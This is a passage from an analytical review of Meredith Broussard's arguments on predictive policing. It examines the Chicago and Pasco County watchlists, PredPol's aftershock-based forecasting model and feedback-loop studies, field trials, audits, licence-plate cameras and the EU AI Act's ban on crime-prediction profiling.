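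His explanation is still the more plausible one, since it fits what he feared at the time. But the harm came through the visits. The same score would have put him in much less danger if an outreach worker had contacted him privately. The RAND researchers found no convincing evidence that the programme had backfired, but they couldn't rule it out, and their data stopped in March 2014. They had so few formal visits to study that they could hardly have detected a harm like his.

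The claim about trust is weaker. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's CompStat meetings, and the list never came up in more than two-thirds of them. That looks more like indifference than blind faith in software. Some officers trusted the list, including the commander who told The Verge, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there."

### Pasco County

Broussard's (2023) other case, described in chapter 4, is a programme that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began in 2011, soon after Chris Nocco became sheriff. The office drew up a watchlist from arrest histories, unspecified intelligence and "arbitrary decisions by police analysts", then sent deputies to monitor and harass the people on it. The programme affected almost 1,000 people over five years.

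Her account follows *Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation that explains how the list worked. Every three months, a computer scored people on their criminal records. They gained points for each arrest, even if the charges were dropped, and for merely being a suspect. Their scores rose further if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as witnesses or victims. Analysts then reviewed the results by hand and chose about 100 names.

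Deputies made more than 12,500 checks in about five years. They visited 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki at least 21 times in under five months, although his only charges came from sneaking into carports with a friend and stealing motorised bicycles. A former corporal said that if families wouldn't cooperate, his team measured their grass and looked for missing house numbers so it could fine them. Two parents said they had welcomed the deputies' involvement, but most of the families interviewed called the visits unhelpful or unbearable.

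The office defended the programme as a way to reduce bias by using objective data, and credited it with a fall in property crime. The newspaper found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco.

Broussard writes that a large percentage of the people on the watchlist were "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour), but she gives no figure. Her claim goes beyond her source, the Tampa Bay Times, which reported that Pasco was overwhelmingly white and that the programme did not appear to target people disproportionately by race. Both statements could be true, depending on what counts as a large percentage. Even so, Pasco is poor evidence that such lists reproduce racism. The reporters did find an imbalance by age. At least 10 per cent of the people listed were under 18, compared with 7.5 per cent of people arrested in the county.

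The sheriff's office kept a separate list of schoolchildren it considered likely to become criminals, based on their grades, attendance and child welfare records. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*, one D grade in a semester, three absences in a quarter or being the victim of a crime could flag a child as "at risk". Broussard reports that parents weren't told, and that police analysts lost access to grades after the investigation.

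Four residents sued in 2021. One was on the watchlist, and the other three were parents of listed children. The sheriff's office denied practising predictive policing, telling Insurance Journal (2021) that the programme relied on people's criminal histories and didn't focus on crimes they might commit. It settled in December 2024, just before trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the office admitted its checks on the plaintiffs had violated the Constitution by going beyond what any visitor may do at a person's door, interfering with family relationships, and denying the plaintiffs due process. The office agreed never to revive the programme and to pay $105,000.

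The sheriff's office was less contrite in its public statement. It called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said it would never apologise for keeping the community safe, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. The office also said that a court had found its written policies constitutional and that it had won every earlier case connected with the programme.

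### Software or police power?

The Pasco case is better evidence about police power than about algorithms. The scoring was crude, and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers called it "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". Analysts made the final choice. A sheriff with a handwritten list could have ordered the same visits and fines. Chicago's first list used more statistics but also involved human selection, and its consequences also depended on what officers did with the names.

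The scores still mattered, because in Pasco they produced a new list of names every three months, whether or not anyone had committed a new crime, and let the sheriff's office describe its choices as objective. This is close to what Broussard means by technochauvinism. But a rule against visiting people without evidence of a crime would have helped the Wojtecki family much more than a better formula.

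The scores also made it hard for people to escape their past arrests. Dalanea Taylor had 14 arrests before she turned 17. When she had been out of prison for nine months without another arrest, deputies said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". Broussard noticed the same problem in gang databases. She told MIT Technology Review that she had learned from Jeff Lane, a sociologist, that people tend to age out of gangs. She guessed that police wouldn't delete their names, and her reporting found no requirement to do so.

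Version 5 of Chicago's list used gang affiliation as an input, so an outdated entry could raise a person's score. The department also kept scores for people who had gone four years without another arrest. When ProPublica asked about the city's gang database for *What is a gang, anyway?*, police said they were working on a way for people to correct their records and be removed. Outdated records are easier to fix than most of the faults Broussard describes, because a department could set an expiry date.

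### The European ban

Since February 2025 the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has also banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to help them assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if objective and verifiable facts already link that person to it.

The word "solely" limits the ban. A European police force that copied Pasco could argue that its list didn't rest on profiling alone because its analysts chose the names. Chicago's first model might also fall outside the ban, because it forecast who would be killed and the ban covers only forecasts of offending. The law still classes both kinds of system as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on data quality and human oversight.

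The ban doesn't apply in Britain, which is outside the EU. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use a system called OASys to estimate how likely people are to reoffend. In April 2025 it emerged that the Ministry of Justice had been studying whether official data could identify people at risk of committing murder. The ministry said the project was only for research and used data on people with at least one conviction. That is a stricter threshold than Chicago's, where one arrest was enough.

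## Patrol software, crime statistics and the history of police surveillance

Chicago and Pasco County used computers to pick out people, while other American police departments have used them to pick out places. Broussard traces the latter practice to CompStat, which William Bratton launched in the 1990s as New York's police commissioner. CompStat involves weekly meetings about crime figures and does not itself forecast crime. Broussard takes her description of it from *Predict and Surveil*, by the sociologist Sarah Brayne. She argues that the meetings taught police to believe in the objectivity of numbers, quoting two other researchers, Melissa Mazmanian and Christine Beckman.

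Broussard finds the same faith in computers in the 1960s. Charlton McIlwain's *Black Software* describes how Thomas J. Watson Jr., the head of IBM, wanted to sell more computers and also to help with President Johnson's War on Poverty. Watson offered IBM's expertise on urban problems that, in McIlwain's view, he didn't understand. Broussard argues that technology companies and the police still deal with each other this way. The IBM story explains why companies seek police customers, but not why police managers want the product. CompStat is better evidence of that, because Bratton ran a police force.

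Broussard takes a much older example from Simone Browne's *Dark Matters*. In eighteenth-century New York, lantern laws required Black and mixed-race people to carry a light at night unless a white person was with them. Josh Scannell, whom Broussard also cites, sees these laws as a precedent for the floodlights that police leave on all night in high-crime areas. The comparison is about who has to live under surveillance, so it would hold even if every crime forecast were accurate.

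Broussard also writes that the current system of American policing began as a slave patrol in Charleston, South Carolina, in the 1700s. She quotes Paige Fernandez of the ACLU, who calls that patrol the country's first modern police department. This account fits the South much better than the country as a whole. Historians such as Roger Lane, writing about Boston, and Eric Monkkonen, writing about American cities generally, describe northern forces that replaced night watchmen and constables and borrowed from London's Metropolitan Police. Boston set up a day force in 1838 and New York followed in 1845, when city governments feared riots and disorder. But the lantern laws came from New York, so northern cities had their own history of policing Black people's movements.

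The origin of a police institution is weak evidence of how its officers use a computer today. Broussard's argument is stronger when she cites recent figures. For example, she quotes the sociologist Rashawn Ray's figure that, among people who are unarmed or not attacking anyone, police kill Black people at 3.5 times the rate for white people.

### How a patrol forecast works

Broussard names Palantir, Clearview AI and PredPol as companies that sell biased software under the label of predictive policing. Clearview doesn't belong on the list because its face search software doesn't forecast anything. Researchers have studied PredPol, which does forecast crime, more closely than most of its competitors. Academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted its method from a model of earthquake aftershocks.

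Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the calculation. The software divides a city into boxes about 150 metres across and estimates the rate of crime in each one:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

μ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past 365 days. The sum has one term for each earlier crime in the box, at time *t*ᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which that extra risk fades. If ω were 0.1 a day, the extra risk would halve about every seven days. The computer ranks the boxes, and officers get a map of the highest-scoring ones to visit when they have time.

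PredPol's formula uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. The company said that leaving out race removed any possibility of civil rights violations. Broussard answers that the records depend on where police have been.

### The feedback loop

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past patrols have left 60 recorded offences in one and 40 in the other. If the department then assigns patrols in proportion to past records, and officers record 20 more offences a month, the first district gains 12 and the second gains eight. After ten months the totals are 180 and 120. The first district still has 60 per cent of the records, so the 200 new ones have not corrected the original error.

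If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with the higher total, the totals after ten months are 260 and 40. The first district then has 87 per cent of the recorded crime but only half of the actual crime. PredPol's maps are closer to this second rule, because they show only the top boxes.

Dividing the number of recorded offences by patrol time would reveal the error, since 12 offences from 60 per cent of the patrols is the same rate as eight from 40 per cent. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) use a mathematical model to prove why the loop occurs, and propose a change to the inputs that lets the software learn the true rates. They also find that including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

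The best-known demonstration uses drug crime in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

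To test for a feedback loop, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them. The forecasts for those places kept rising compared with the rest of the city. This shows only what would happen if patrols did find more crime. Lum's summary for the research group HRDAG, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), mentions another assumption, that people commit drug crimes where they live. Street dealing may be more concentrated than drug use, in which case some of the gap between the survey and the arrests would reflect real differences in where drug crime happens.

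*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates PredPol's method and ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore and finds feedback loops in both. PredPol's method was fairer on average but amplified bias faster, and the extra patrols often went to white neighbourhoods. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so it can't correct for bias already in the records. It still suggests that feedback loops can push patrols towards or away from white neighbourhoods, depending on the city, and that they would continue without the software.

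### Do crime statistics record arrests?

Broussard told getAbstract that crime statistics record where arrests have happened, not where crime has happened. That fairly describes Oakland's drug data, but not recorded burglaries, most of which come from victims' calls. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, made this point in the company's defence when he told reporters for The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that the software used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves".

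His defence has two weaknesses. First, police and outside experts told The Markup that the data also included incidents reported by officers. PredPol advised departments not to forecast drug crime, but four did so anyway. Second, victims report crimes at different rates. According to federal surveys, victims reported 40 per cent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims of violence were less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 per cent less often than people earning $25,000 or less.

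Differences like these can produce the same false picture as biased patrols. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 per cent of them in one and 40 per cent in the other, the records again show 60 and 40. In a 2021 paper, Nil-Jana Akpinar and two colleagues examined how unequal victim reporting affects predictive policing. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) lists trust in institutions and access to ways of reporting among the possible reasons for such gaps. It also warns that finding an unusual pattern of reports does not measure how much crime goes unreported.

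So Broussard's premise is wrong for most of the crimes that PredPol was meant to forecast, but her conclusion is still partly right. Forecasts based on victims' reports can still lead to too many patrols in poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The cause would then be who calls the police as well as whom the police watch, and changing officers' behaviour would fix only part of the problem.

### What happened when police used it

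The main evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a trial that its founders helped to run in Los Angeles. On 510 test days across three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, a crime analyst and the algorithm each drew a map of 20 boxes for a shift. The officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know there were two kinds. Both maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

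The algorithm's boxes contained 4.2 per cent of those crimes and the analysts' boxes 2.2 per cent. Mohler and colleagues estimated that, with an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 per cent on the algorithm's days and by 3.5 per cent on the analysts' days, though the smaller fall could have been due to chance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, calls the difference between the two falls statistically significant. But in 2018 two members of the team and another researcher wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had.

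The trial is awkward for Broussard in that the software forecast crime better than the Los Angeles analysts, who worked in the CompStat manner, putting their boxes on clusters of recent crimes. But the software's advantage was small in absolute terms, since about 96 per cent of the crimes happened outside its boxes. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the RAND Corporation found no fall in crime from a similar tool in Shreveport, Louisiana.

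The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reached a much harsher verdict on PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey. Of 23,631 forecasts made in 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate below half a per cent. PredPol maintained that patrols prevented the crimes it forecast. If so, a wrong forecast would be hard to tell from a successful patrol. This is largely not a problem for the Plainfield analysis, because officers there said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, and The Markup excluded the few forecast areas they had happened to visit.

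The two results are closer than they look. The Los Angeles officers received roughly 8,700 of the algorithm's boxes, and 81 of the targeted crimes happened inside them, just under one per hundred boxes. Serious crime on a single block during a single shift is rare, so almost any forecast that precise will usually be wrong. The low success rate doesn't prove that the software had no predictive value, but officers who arrive in a box expecting a crime will nearly always be mistaken, and that could affect how they treat the people they find there.

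Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, went back to the Los Angeles trial to look at race. They found no significant difference between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people arrested. Total arrests in each division didn't rise either, but there were about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts'. In the Southwest division, officers arrested 71 Black people in the analysts' boxes and 158 in the algorithm's. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes.

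This is good evidence that the software added little racial bias to arrests beyond what the analysts' maps already produced. It can't show that either kind of map was fair, since both groups of officers may have shared the same bias. The study also left out stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. These results are compatible with Broussard's claim that such software reproduces existing discrimination, but a claim that it makes discrimination worse would need other evidence.

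In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied PredPol in an unnamed jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the police there added burglary to the crimes covered by their daytime forecasts, which moved some of the boxes on the map where the software predicted crime. The software kept calculating the old boxes, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious crime by about three offences per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that it had moved to neighbouring areas. But the racial gap in arrests for serious violence grew, because arrests of white people fell. There were also signs that more Black people were arrested in traffic incidents.

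Patrols that prevent burglaries leave fewer burglaries in the records, which weakens the feedback loop, while traffic stops add records and strengthen it. Whether the loop grows therefore depends heavily on which crimes a department chooses to forecast. Broussard mentions a project that illustrates the importance of this choice by mapping the risk of white-collar crime, with hot spots on Wall Street.

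### Who received the patrols, and who stopped using them

The Markup's 2021 investigation covered far more places than any of these studies. Its reporters and Gizmodo's found 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 police agencies on an unsecured server and analysed them. The Markup found that in 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas with fewer forecasts than the median, or none. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. At one low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, the software forecast 2,900 crimes in 29 months, compared with 154 in a mostly white area four miles away.

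In *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (2022), the journalist Jesse Singal objected, with some justification, that the investigation showed much less than its headline implied. A map with more boxes in Black neighbourhoods isn't wrong if more people there are victims of burglary, and MacDonald argued that the software protected the places most at risk. The Markup also found that arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day. The investigation establishes who would bear the burden of extra patrols, but not that the forecasts were false or that they led to more arrests.

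Police interest had been strong at first. In a 2014 survey cited by Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38 per cent of police representatives said their departments already used predictive policing, and 70 per cent expected to adopt it within two to five years. In California, Oakland turned it down, and Milpitas and Richmond dropped PredPol. Birmingham, Alabama, and Fort Myers, Florida, were still signing up in late 2019, but Los Angeles stopped using the software in April 2020 and Elgin did the same that July. Elgin's deputy chief called it "bias by proxy". Police in Decatur, Georgia, were still defending it in 2021.

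PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, which said it had not bought Geolitica's forecasting code. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, another crime-forecasting business, so patrol forecasting continued without PredPol.

### Licence-plate readers

Broussard thinks it is probably acceptable for a transport authority to use cameras to read licence plates automatically and charge tolls, if it doesn't keep the data for long. She sees a problem when police use the same equipment to track everyone's movements and store the data indefinitely. The distinction is useful because it depends on how people use the camera rather than on its accuracy.

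By 2026 this kind of tracking had become much more common than patrol forecasting had ever been. *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that one company, Flock Safety, operates 80,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. Much of the controversy is about sharing the data, which limiting storage wouldn't prevent. California sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for giving plate data to police in other states. A local broadcaster had found at least 550 immigration-related searches of the city's data in nine months. Flock denies sharing customers' data or giving federal agents secret access.

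Some cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, have ended their contracts, but San Diego's city council renewed funding for its cameras last year against the advice of the city's privacy board. A 2022 ordinance created the board and requires public approval of surveillance technology. The cameras cluster in poorer and less white areas. Even Sean Elo-Rivera, the council member who led the opposition, accepts that the technology helps fight crime. The police say they regularly audit who uses the data.

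### Repair or abandonment

Broussard ends her account of police technology by saying that reform "will not be found in machines". But she called herself "a big fan of algorithmic audits" in a 2022 interview with The Markup, and she has worked with the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm on Pilot, a platform for testing algorithms. According to LLRX, she suggests that auditors start by asking what it means for an algorithm to work or fail, and for whom it fails.

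The two positions are compatible if the order matters. Broussard wants to "fix the human system" before the police introduce any digital one, whereas a hospital or a lender can test and repair its software now. Her examples suggest a rough way to decide which software to repair. The kidney formula is worth correcting because the correction gives a patient an earlier place on the transplant list. A corrected patrol map still sends officers to a street, and whether that helps the residents depends on what the officers do there and whether people want them.

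PredPol's history shows that an audit can achieve little when nobody has to act on it. In 2018 researchers led by one of the company's founders calculated that its software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the software somewhat less accurate. The company didn't adopt it or send the study to its customers, and MacDonald said the change would have reduced protection for vulnerable neighbourhoods. The Markup could carry out its outside audit only because of the unsecured server, and just one of the 38 agencies gave it more than a few days of patrol records.

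Human checks have limits too. The supervisor who checked the match in Robert Williams's case approved it within four minutes. In *Fairness Deconstructed*, Movva (2021) argues that software advising judges on bail can pass a mathematical test of fairness while judges use its scores in different ways, so testing the output alone can't show whether the decisions are fair. Movva would rather use the data to study how the justice system treats communities than to score individuals.

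Besides repairing or abandoning crime forecasts, a city can keep them and change how it responds. Newark, New Jersey, used crime data and land records to identify where aggravated assaults were likely, and found that many were happening in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. This fits Broussard's advice to choose the right tool for the task and is a counterexample to any blanket rule against forecasting crime.

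Balakrishnan thinks Broussard's remedies overlook money. He argues that automating judgment is very profitable, so technochauvinism will outlast any refutation, and that companies often co-opt efforts to regulate them. He also wanted more on how communities could design software themselves. His criticism of her remedies is fair, because auditing is also a business, and a company that pays for its own audit has some power over it. The criticism is less fair to her history, in which IBM's search for customers is central. Profit also doesn't explain every case. Federal grants and academic research supported Chicago's list, and Broussard says the programme in Pasco County was the sheriff's idea.
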